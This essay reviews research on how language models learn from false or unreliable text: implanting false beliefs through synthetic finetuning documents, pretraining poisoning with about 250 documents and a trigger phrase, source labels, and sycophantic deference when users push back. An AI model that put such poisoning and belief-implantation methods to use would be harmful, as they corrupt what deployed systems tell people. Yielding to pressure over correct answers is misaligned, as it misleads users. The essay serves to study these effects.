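The strongest evidence that a label can protect learning comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, where marking the useful text undid much of the damage done by junk. Each useful biography appeared 100 times. The junk biographies came from a pool of 100 million people, so most of those people never appeared and few appeared more than once. Models learned almost nothing about the people in the junk, but training on the junk still interfered with learning the useful biographies.

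More training reduced the damage. When each useful biography appeared 300 times, models without a marker stored a third as much as models trained on 100 appearances with no junk, while models with a marker stored as much as the junk-free models. When Allen-Zhu and Li made the junk repetitive by drawing it from only 1,000 people, the models learned the useful facts as well as they did without junk.

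Allen-Zhu and Li also report that putting the marker on the junk works equally well. So the marker only has to separate the two kinds of text, without meaning "trust this", for the model to avoid wasting capacity on facts it will never need. They compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia, and argue that models would discover on their own which sites are rich in knowledge. That may well be true of widely repeated knowledge. But accuracy played no part in the experiment, and a marker on a propaganda site whose claims appear all over the web should help a model learn the propaganda.

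### An experiment that would separate reliability from style

To test whether labels make models sensitive to reliability, researchers would have to vary sources' accuracy while keeping their style, subjects and repetition the same. They could invent 100 websites that all use the same templates to publish worked calculations and biographies of fictional people. Half of the sites, chosen at random, would get 95% of their calculations right, and the rest would get 60% right. Calculations are useful because a model that has learned arithmetic can check them without relying on other pages.

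The researchers would test this with biographies in which, for each person, one accurate site and one inaccurate site gave different birthplaces equally often. They would train one model with the site names in front of the pages and another with the names shuffled, so that they no longer identified each page's source. Then they would ask both models where each person was born, without mentioning a site. If only the first model gave the accurate sites' answers more often, it would have learned more from sources with a better record, and neither style nor topic could explain the difference. The training would be manageable, since Gao and colleagues trained each of their main models in about two days on 32 processors.

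Even then, the model might have learned less from the inaccurate sites only because random arithmetic mistakes are hard to predict. The researchers could test this by training a third model in which the inaccurate sites always make the same mistake, such as forgetting to carry the one, so that their answers are about as predictable as correct ones. If the preference for accurate sites disappeared, the model would have been avoiding unpredictable sources, and it could still learn falsehoods from a source that was consistently wrong.

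## When does training on false text lead a model to accept it?

If the true and false versions of a claim are equally common in the training text, a model that only matches their frequencies will split the probability evenly between them. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models would still prefer one version, training small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once solved wrongly.

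### Random errors and consistent errors

Each of the 5,000 problems came with step-by-step solutions. In one set of training texts, the wrong solution contained a random slip, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as multiplying out a(b + c) to get ab + c. Unlike random slips, wrong solutions that share a rule are a coherent falsehood, meaning a body of false claims that follow one consistent rule or story.

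Researchers usually measure a model's preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the correct one is more probable. This exaggerates the preference when an error can take several forms. Suppose there are ten possible wrong answers, and a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong one 5%. The correct answer is more probable in every comparison, yet the model is just as likely to produce a wrong answer as the correct one. If the errors instead follow a single false rule, there is only one wrong answer, which gets the full remaining 50%, and the correct answer has no advantage. A pairwise test could therefore make models seem to reject random errors and accept coherent ones even if they treated both the same.

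Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error-generating software could produce:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

A network that matches the training frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, no matter how many forms the error can take. The last column of the table covers only problems whose two answers were the same length, because shorter answers tend to get higher probabilities.

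| Network size (parameters) | Random errors: pairs the correct answer won | Random errors: correct answer's share | One false rule: correct answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 49.3% |

The network with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability against random errors, and 59.4% on a second collection of problems. This is a much weaker preference for the truth than the pairwise figure of 87.4% suggests. The low shares of the smaller networks don't mean that they favored errors, because a network with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct answer only 64.1% of the probability on a related set of problems, even when its training text contained no false solutions.

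The 59.0% may also be slightly too high, because the measure ignores wrong answers that the software never produces. If the network assigned some probability to those answers when predicting an error, the correct answer's share would rise even if the network didn't favor it.

When the wrong solutions all followed a single false rule, no network in the table preferred the correct answer, and the networks' preference depended on how common the false solutions were. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, networks preferred its answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. Random errors had less effect, even in large numbers. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, a network with 86 million parameters still gave the correct answer 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% that would match its frequency in training.

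Splitting probability among wrong answers distorts the measurement, but it helps a user who sees only the most probable answer. A correct answer with 30% of the probability still ranks first when ten wrong answers have 7% each. On new problems, the networks with 86 million parameters got 52.8% right after training on random errors and 35.5% right after training on false rules.

Networks did not filter out consistent errors in ordinary prose either. Krestnikov replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Networks trained on both versions preferred the original paragraph in slightly fewer than half of the pairs.

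However, models sometimes favor the correct answer even when a false rule is consistent. One rule added the same amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct. The correct answer's share against this rule was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and higher in the smaller networks. Krestnikov has no explanation for the exception.

### Compression and predictability

An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper attributed the preference for truth to compression. A network can store the correct rules compactly but has to memorize each random error separately, so training might favour whichever system has the shorter description. On this account, more complicated false systems should do worse.

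One experiment seemed to confirm this. Adding a second false rule, with a random choice between the two for each problem, raised the proportion of pairs in which the correct answer was more probable from 47% to 79%. But the correct answer's share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule had only split the wrong answers' probability between two alternatives. A test with false rules that stored between 1 and 64 constants failed for a similar reason, and Krestnikov withdrew the argument.

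The predictability of the errors seems to matter more than the length of their description. In another experiment, Krestnikov scored every network against the same list of possible wrong answers but varied how the ones in the training text were chosen. When the choice was random, a network with 474 million parameters assigned 54.9% of the probability to the correct answer. When the error depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern the network could learn, that share fell to 43.4%. The same contrast appeared in networks with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

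The correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that fit the pattern. Its lower share could reflect less confidence in the correct arithmetic, so it doesn't show that the networks had come to prefer the false answers.

A vigilant hearer can catch a consistent error by testing it. If she doubts that a(b + c) = ab + c, she can try 2(3 + 4), find that it is 14 and not 10, and then distrust every answer that relies on the rule. A network gains from such a check only if the result helps it predict the text. Krestnikov's networks also started with no knowledge, so unlike a large pretrained model, they had no earlier beliefs that could count against a false rule.

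### Implanting false beliefs in a large model

Slocum and colleagues tried to overturn the beliefs of Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training. For each of 24 false claims, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million per claim in total. Each set was coherent because its documents all supported a single detailed story about a world in which the claim was true. The researchers then finetuned Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

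They chose claims that differed in how far they conflicted with what Llama had learned in pretraining.

| Type of claim | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after Llama's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event |
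| Subtle technical claim | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Scientific knowledge, on closer inspection |
| Egregious claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The finetuned models consistently used all but the egregious claims in practical tasks such as writing code. They also used these claims in estimates several steps removed from them. The model that had read about inverse-cube gravity, for example, changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The beliefs carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

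Most of the beliefs also persisted when challenged. Belief fell only slightly when the researchers told the models that they had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. When another language model argued against the claims over four turns, the finetuned models often argued back with details from the invented story. Longer reasoning also made little difference. After Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, had learned a false claim in the same way, it changed its position in at most about 10% of its chains of reasoning. In one, it acknowledged that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F but still chose 450°F.

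Slocum and colleagues looked inside the models with linear probes of the kind used to find truth directions. Except for the most egregious claims, the probes tended to classify the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to tell true from false. These probes identified most of the false claims, but they missed every one about events after the model's training data and three of the five about earlier events.

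A probe that identifies a false claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. For instance, the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and a probe could pick up traces of those words.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found similar evidence with a different tool, which translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong", which were common when Qwen3-8B processed a false statement. After finetuning on documents that supported the statement, these words largely disappeared. The finetuned model still registered other false statements as false, so the change was fairly specific to the claim. But this kind of finetuning also made the models worse at telling real places and organizations from invented ones.

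*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that this kind of finetuning produced the intended belief, because the model may be playing a role or may apply the claim only in some contexts. Llama's behaviour with inverse cube gravity fits the second description, since it used the law to solve problems but called it false when criticizing a text. Role-play is a less likely explanation for the more plausible claims. When Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, it did so in reply to direct questions but mostly stopped when they asked it to scrutinize its beliefs.

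### Plausibility as a limit on acceptance

Models were more likely to accept a false claim after finetuning if they had already found it likely beforehand. Slocum and colleagues gave the original Llama multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option. Across the 24 claims, this probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in belief on most tests. Llama's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted belief less well.

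Implausible claims also needed more documents. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but belief in the egregious claims kept increasing beyond that. Using a greater variety of documents also increased belief. For one egregious claim, training repeatedly on 2,000 documents produced belief in 50% of answers, compared with 80% for the same amount of training on 40,000 different ones.

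This resembles the way people check what they are told against what they already believe. Llama readily accepted claims about events after its training data ended, much as a person accepts a claim when they know nothing that conflicts with it. But a person who notices a conflict may also come to trust the speaker less. Slocum and colleagues' experiments show a model resisting a claim, but not whether it learned to distrust the documents that contained it. Researchers could test this by putting an egregious claim and an unrelated plausible one in the same documents, then checking whether the plausible one is harder to implant than it is without the egregious one.

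The resistance may also have a different cause from human checking. Llama's pretraining data included thousands of texts that depend on the inverse square law, such as physics exercises and descriptions of orbits. Finetuning may teach the model a new answer about gravity without changing everything connected to the old one. That would explain why the old law reappeared when the model had to criticize a text. The model would not need to consider the new claim and reject it for this to happen.

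Prior knowledge also helps when true and false statements compete. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 well-established subjects. Some were true and others were plausible falsehoods, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal.

| Proportion of statements that were false | How often models favoured the false answer |
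|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or more | Over 55% |

Krestnikov's networks, which had no earlier training, showed no preference between the correct answer and the usual false rules when both were equally common. In the same situation, the Qwen models favoured the false answer much less than half the time, as one would expect if earlier training still influenced them. This comparison is rough because many of the Qwen models' answers matched neither alternative. The share of these unclear answers changed little as the proportion of false statements grew, so the models were mostly replacing correct answers with false ones rather than becoming unsure.

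Churina and colleagues found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialized ones, which doesn't fit the idea that well-established beliefs are the hardest to change. They also found that beliefs tended to change suddenly after long periods of stability, so a fact could appear stable in a test during training shortly before the model stopped accepting it.

### Warnings at the top of the page

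Llama differed most clearly from a vigilant reader when Slocum and colleagues labelled its training documents as false. Each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and had been "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also explained which parts were false. The warnings reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Attributing each document to "Makebelievistan" didn't reduce belief either.

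Llama could understand the warnings. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, models easily identified the warning and recognized that the documents were false. The original Llama also rated most of the unlabelled documents as obviously synthetic, often nearly as obviously as the labelled ones, yet it came to believe what they said. In this case, a model could represent a source as unreliable without learning less from it.

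The finetuned models rated the documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original Llama did. For some plausible claims, they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A person who believes a false story may similarly overestimate the credibility of the articles that convinced her.

The content of the documents mattered more than how trustworthy they looked. The models believed the claim more when the researchers revised poor-quality documents to support it more directly and to agree better with the invented story. Making the documents more realistic or changing the reputation of the people they cited had much less effect. Training on a varied collection of documents had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved the models' ability to apply the claim elsewhere.

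People often forget that a claim was labeled false, as the experiments with advertising claims showed. The model probably failed for a different reason, since every document began with the warning and the model could use it while predicting the rest. In principle, it could have learned to predict such claims only after a warning.

But little in Llama's finetuning data would have trained it to confine the claim to pages with warnings. Presumably very few of the ordinary web pages mentioned the same subject and contradicted the documents, so a model that treated the claim as true everywhere would predict the finetuning text about as well as one that treated it as true only on pages with warnings. In the experiments with reliability tags, by contrast, the first stage included questions whose answers conflicted with the unreliable definitions. If this explanation is right, warnings would work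 better when the training data mixes labelled falsehoods with unlabelled truths about the same subject.

An instruction to pretend did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues finetuned the model on conversations instead of documents and began each with a message that a set of claims was false but that the model must pretend they were true. Afterwards, without the message, the model no longer asserted the claims. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its usual, truthful character. The same instruction at the top of a document weakened the effect of training but didn't prevent it. A model may need a reason why someone would write a false text, as well as the information that it is false, so that it can attribute the text to a character other than its own.

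### How many false documents are enough?

A rumour or a deliberate attack is unlikely to fill half of a model's training data. Many researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to corrupt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

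The attack worked on models of every size with 250 planted documents, and it didn't work with 100. Its success depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

The trigger phrase in Souly and colleagues' attack didn't appear in the clean text, so nothing there taught the models what else should follow it. In that respect, the attack is like a false claim about something nobody else has written about. A page about the fastest animal competes with every other page on the subject, and Churina and colleagues' results suggest that the balance between them matters a great deal. The attack therefore doesn't show that 250 web pages can make any model believe anything.

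False medical claims may be an intermediate case. NYU Langone describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful medical content. In a very large collection, even that percentage could be many documents.

Attackers also have to get their text into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that plant text in public discussion sections on websites. They stress that the text has an effect only if web crawlers collect it and developers' filters don't remove it, and they conclude that such attacks are feasible.

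### Repeating a claim and using it

A model can learn to repeat a false statement without relying on it much. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each of several countries. In direct tests, the models favoured the false capital at least 95.8% of the time.

The researchers also had the models play a game in which a fixed rule picked a country's capital from eight cities, based only on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. One question, for example, was whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. The rule picked the false capital between 2.7% and 21.3% of the time, depending on the model. After the same amount of training on true statements, the range was 0.3% to 6.9%.

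These models had learned something false about France but made little use of it, whereas Slocum and colleagues' models widely used the false claims they had learned. A likely explanation is that Slocum and colleagues' documents were much more varied, but the models and tests also differed.

Conversely, a model can lose a specific false detail but keep the misleading story. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

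After training on the posts, a Qwen3.5 model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires. Only seven of those gave the figure of 183, so searching the answers for that number would have missed more than half of the false accounts. Tian and Rizoiu then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that used the correct number but described the charges as "arrests for arson" still led to false reports of arrests in 58.3% of answers, while passages that gave the inflated number but described the charges correctly led to none. The researchers compare this with human memory, since people tend to remember the gist of a story longer than its exact figures.

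### From finetuning to pretraining

Finetuning is unusually well suited to making a model accept a false claim, because the model trains on thousands of documents about one subject at the end of its training, with few others to contradict them. In pretraining, the same documents would be scattered among pages that support the true version, and the model would go on learning from other text afterwards. According to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), models that acquire a piece of knowledge during pretraining tend to forget it later. The researchers had to keep adding paraphrases of fictional texts, in varying amounts, for the finished model to retain them. Souly and colleagues likewise found that further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened one of their attacks.

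However, further training doesn't always make a model forget a false claim. When Tian and Rizoiu continued to train some of their models on text that didn't mention the affected countries, the models gave the false capitals more often. Text that never contradicts a false belief may leave it in place.

Finetuning on a single subject can also affect how a model responds to unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied models trained on false claims about cakes, Roman concrete and other subjects, and found traces of the training in their activations. Slocum and colleagues saw similar traces even when their models processed unrelated web pages. Some models also brought up the implanted subject when nobody had asked about it. They did this less when ordinary web pages were mixed into the training data, or when every synthetic document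 started with a special tag that the model didn't have to predict. The tag helped the model learn when to bring up the subject, but the model still accepted the claim.

Direct evidence from pretraining points in the same general direction, but the effects are less dramatic. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding documents relevant to a fact tended to help models learn it and removing them tended to hinder learning, though neither worked every time. Souly and colleagues found that in both pretraining and finetuning, the number of planted documents mattered more than their proportion of the training data, which is some reason to think that models respond to text in similar ways in the two stages.

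The results probably carry over best to claims that few other texts discuss. When the hoax papers on bixonimania appeared, a model's training data would have contained no page saying that the disease didn't exist, and an eye condition caused by screens doesn't contradict basic medicine. A model is much less likely to accept a hoax about gravity, because centuries of physics writing would contradict it.

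## Do trained models weigh sources when they read?

A chatbot that finds the bixonimania papers through a web search is reading them rather than training on them. It shows vigilance when the same page would change its answer less if it came from a less trustworthy source. Researchers can test this much as psychologists test people, by keeping a claim the same and changing who makes it or why.

### Motives in a short story and in a real advert

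Wu and colleagues began with the circle-counting game, in which Player 2 either gets Player 1's advice or spies on Player 1's actual answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. A time limit doesn't make a model uncertain, so the researchers added noise to the pictures, and first guesses were then right only 18% to 44% of the time. Both models shifted their guesses further toward a spied answer than toward advice, and further when the players were cooperating than when they were competing.

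When the models reasoned step by step first, they moved more than 60% of the way toward the other player's number in three of four cases, while people moved about a third of the way. Wu and colleagues suspect that reasoning can inflate trust. But the other player had easier pictures, so moving that far may have been sensible.

In the second task, ten models rated a recommended credit card, house or medicine, with the same range of advisers and incentives that Oktar and colleagues had used with people. Each model also rated how much it trusted each adviser and how attractive each incentive was, and the researchers used those ratings in the Bayesian model to predict the language model's opinion of the product. For four large models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the predictions correlated with the models' actual opinions at 0.79 to 0.91. For three small models,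 the correlations were only 0.29 to 0.61. Among the models trained to reason at length, the correlations were about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and only 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it was the customer itself but −0.14 when it was helping a customer.

These correlations measure consistency, because the predictions start from a model's own trust ratings. A model that consistently trusted the wrong people would still score well. The four large models also agreed more closely with people (0.92 to 0.94) than with the Bayesian model. This is unsurprising, since they were trained to predict human writing, which includes a lot about salesmen on commission.

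The results were far worse on real adverts. Wu and colleagues took transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three of the large models about the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. Correlations with the Bayesian model ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all twelve combinations of model and prompt, significantly in eight, but the highest was only 0.31. With that instruction, the fit was better for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest in ten of twelve comparisons, and zero for both in the other two. This supports the idea that other details distract the models from the speaker's motives.

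Part of the drop probably comes from the test. The advisers in the credit card story differ widely in closeness and pay, whereas every YouTuber in the sample is a paid stranger, so a model has much less variation to track. Wu and colleagues also compare the advert ratings only with the Bayesian model, not with people's ratings, and even experienced viewers of such adverts may not do much better.

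### Named sources and stated reliability

Models treat some kinds of source as more credible than others when two texts in the prompt conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models contradictory information from governments, newspapers, private individuals and social media users. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and governments came first in the combined ranking. No model's preferences were circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). The models also preferred the more popular of two sources, which is reasonable only if popular sources are more accurate.

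Such rankings don't show whether a model gives each source the right amount of weight. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) comes closer. It told models how often a source is right, then had the source endorse a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The table gives a measure of how often this misled each model.

| Model family | Source said to be right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
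| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The 58.6% is not evidence of gullibility, because even a fairly confident model should sometimes defer to a reliable source. Suppose a model is 80% sure of one answer to a question with four options and thinks the other three are equally likely. A source that is right 90% of the time picks one of those three. If the source's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, Bayes' rule makes its answer 66% likely to be right and the model's own answer 29%, so the model should switch. If the source is right only half the time, the model's own answer is still 71% likely, and the model should keep it. The Gemma and Claude models behaved roughly like this. The GPT model hardly changed its answers, which would also be right if it was very sure of them. Only the Qwen model's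 behavior is hard to defend, since it followed a usually wrong source as often as a usually right one.

### Numbers that cannot be right

In ordinary use nobody supplies a source's accuracy, and the reader has to judge the evidence itself. *Trust, but Don't Verify* tested this with workplace chat threads in which four sources disagree, for example about the share of customers a company keeps. One of them, an analyst, sometimes gives a bare figure and sometimes describes a sound method. In the crucial version the method is sound but the statistics are impossible, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts. The correct interval is

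$$0.75 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{2400}},$$

or about 73.3% to 76.7%, which is nearly sixty times wider.

The paper scores the analyst's influence by how far the model's estimate $m$ moves from the other sources' average $o$ toward the analyst's figure $f$, calculated as $(m-o)/(f-o)$. If the analyst says 50%, the others average 80% and the model settles on 65%, the score is 0.5. Describing a sound method raised the analyst's influence a lot. Adding valid statistics raised it further, and adding impossible ones instead produced about 74% of that further gain. Technical jargon that didn't suit the problem had almost no effect, so scientific language alone wasn't enough. The models responded to the style of competent analysis, mostly without checking its numbers.

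The models were also less consistent at spotting flaws in isolation than the headline finding suggests. All six nearly always caught the impossible interval when asked to review it alone. But they identified the flaw in the marketing example, which takes some knowledge of permutation tests, at most 23% of the time, and they also criticized every valid claim. The comparison with people is uncertain too, because the paper gives no human results for these threads. It argues that obviously impossible precision puts people off, but few people reading a busy chat would work out an interval's width.

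A general request to think critically made little difference. Asking the models to check that each source's statistics were consistent often reduced the influence of valid statistics as well as impossible ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 became much better at telling them apart. That instruction was a checklist that named the same kinds of flaw the researchers had planted.

| Model | Influence with impossible statistics: without → with checklist | Influence with valid statistics: without → with checklist |
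|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |

*Trust, but Don't Verify* calls the outcome of all this prompting "blanket skepticism" because models that came to distrust the impossible statistics also came to distrust the valid ones. That is too harsh on the checklist. The gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, and GPT-5.4 trusted the valid ones almost as much as before. The models could apply a check that someone else had chosen for them, but they were not in the habit of choosing it themselves.

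Some of the same threads mentioned a source's interests, which changed the analyst's influence by only 0.018, compared with 0.445 for describing a sound method. This seems to conflict with the credit card results, but the hints were oblique (a bank's analyst had "priced their B round"), and some of the supposed conflicts of interest were closer to recommendations, such as a remark that an epidemiologist's model had predicted the spring surge early. The result is therefore only weak evidence that models ignore motives, though it better supports the narrower claim that they don't infer motives the text leaves unstated.

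### Bad advice about a solvable puzzle

A reader who can work out the answer herself has less need to judge the adviser. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use this advantage. Their models played Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A second model, which had been shown the solution, gave advice meant either to help the player or to make it fail.

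A player scores +1 for following good advice or resisting bad advice, and −1 for doing the opposite. The vigilance score is the average over the puzzles where the advice could have made a difference. In the last column, the researchers warned the player that the adviser might be trying to mislead it.

| Player | Puzzles solved alone | Vigilance without warning | Vigilance with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
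| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast were almost equally good at the game. With a hostile adviser and no warning, GPT-5 still solved 88% of the puzzles. Judging by its score on bad advice, Grok solved only about a quarter, though it could have won by ignoring the advice. Evidently, a model that is good at a task won't necessarily use that skill to check what it is told, but five models are too few to show that skill and checking are unrelated.

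GPT-5's score also needs a caveat because the model solved everything alone. Good advice couldn't improve its results, so its score depends entirely on resisting bad advice, and a player that ignored all advisers would have scored a perfect 1. GPT-5 may still have considered the advice, since most of the models, though not Claude Sonnet 4, used fewer reasoning tokens when the advice was good. Models that resisted bad advice used more tokens than they did alone, while those that followed it generally used fewer.

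### Telling a correction from pressure

Often the doubtful source is the user. When a user objects to an answer, the model may have made a mistake or the user may be wrong, and counting how often the model gives in can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, solve this with signal detection theory, a method for separating how well someone tells two situations apart from how readily they say yes. Let $H$ be the proportion of objections a model accepts when the user is right, and $F$ the proportion it accepts when the user is wrong. Then

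$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The first number measures discrimination, and the second measures reluctance to give in. A model that accepts 90% of correct objections and 40% of wrong ones has a $d'$ of 1.53, and so does a model that accepts 60% and 10%. The second model is more stubborn but no more vigilant.

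Basta and colleagues found questions that each model answered consistently, whether rightly or wrongly, then had a simulated user push for a different answer. The user gave no reasons, only a flat denial, a claim of expertise, a repeated assertion or the name of a textbook. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were best at distinguishing correct users from mistaken ones, with a $d'$ between 1.5 and 1.8, and gave in to a mistaken user at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned correct answers in 96% to 100% of conversations when the user pushed for a different answer, but in only 4% when the user just asked it to double-check.

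The same Llama model sensibly gave less weight to a stranger on commission in the credit card story. It could judge a third party's motives when the story stated them, but it gave in to almost anything from the person it was talking to.

The most telling result is that citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to concede than plain disagreement did, and made four of them worse at telling whether the user was right. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that knew which textbooks exist should have found the task easier. Forceful wording had little effect, though it made the two GPT-6 models slightly less likely to concede.

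A model could achieve a high $d'$ without weighing the user at all. Models are presumably less confident in the answers they get wrong, so a model could recheck its work and give in wherever its confidence was low. When the user's message contains no reasons, though, that is about the best anyone could do.

Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only if the change held up on re-examination. When the user claimed authority, this instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to a mistaken user from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna changed its answers less often but was no better at distinguishing valid corrections from mistaken ones.

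Giving in during an argument did not predict giving in to a more consequential request. In a second study, the models worked as customer-service agents who could change an account's email address only if the system confirmed the customer's identity. In this task, the agent had a rule to follow and a fact it could check. Five of the seven models, including Llama, never made the change without confirmation, however the customer pressed. Ministral 3B had the most violations, with 58 in 672 conversations, 45 of them after the customer claimed to be someone in authority.

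### What comes from pretraining and what from post-training

Nearly all the models so far were finished assistants, so their behaviour could come from pretraining or post-training. The best way to tell which is to compare a model before and after post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) did this with thirteen open checkpoints, from purely pretrained models to released assistants. In every pretrained model, a claim from a professor already had more influence than a claim from an unreliable source. Post-training changed the size of these effects and made models less likely to switch answers.

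The tendency to give in to users had a different origin, in post-training. When a user objected without offering a reason or an alternative answer, pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model dropped its answer more often than its pretrained version did, regardless of how certain it had been.

This division makes sense given the prediction objective. On the web, other writers tend to build on what a professor says and dispute what a crank says, so ranking the two helps a model predict the text that follows. The pretrained models' firmness probably doesn't count as vigilance, though, because speakers who have just given an answer tend to stick to it, and a model that predicts conversation would reproduce that pattern.

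Other comparisons broadly agree. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) compared four open models with their pretrained versions and attributed the models' high susceptibility to users' misinformation to post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found components in Llama-3.1-8B that carry a user's stated opinion toward the answer. These components already exist after pretraining, but the ten strongest have more than twice the effect after post-training. The components that retrieve the answer are almost unchanged. Post-training therefore seems to amplify a tendency to follow users' opinions that is already present after pretraining.

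Deferring to a user and deferring to a cited source also look like separate problems inside the model. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a supposedly verified source endorsed a wrong answer, seven of eight models gave up between 45% and 88% of the answers they had originally got right. In three families of open models, removing an activation direction associated with sources reduced deference to sources more than deference to users, and removing the direction for users did the reverse. Training a model to resist pressure from users may therefore leave it just as likely to accept false claims that appear to come from an official source.

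Post-training also has benefits. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), the average score for resisting misinformation on school mathematics problems rose from 0.16 before post-training to 0.42 after it, while the score for accepting valid corrections fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. Neither score changed much on common-sense questions, which have no calculation to redo.

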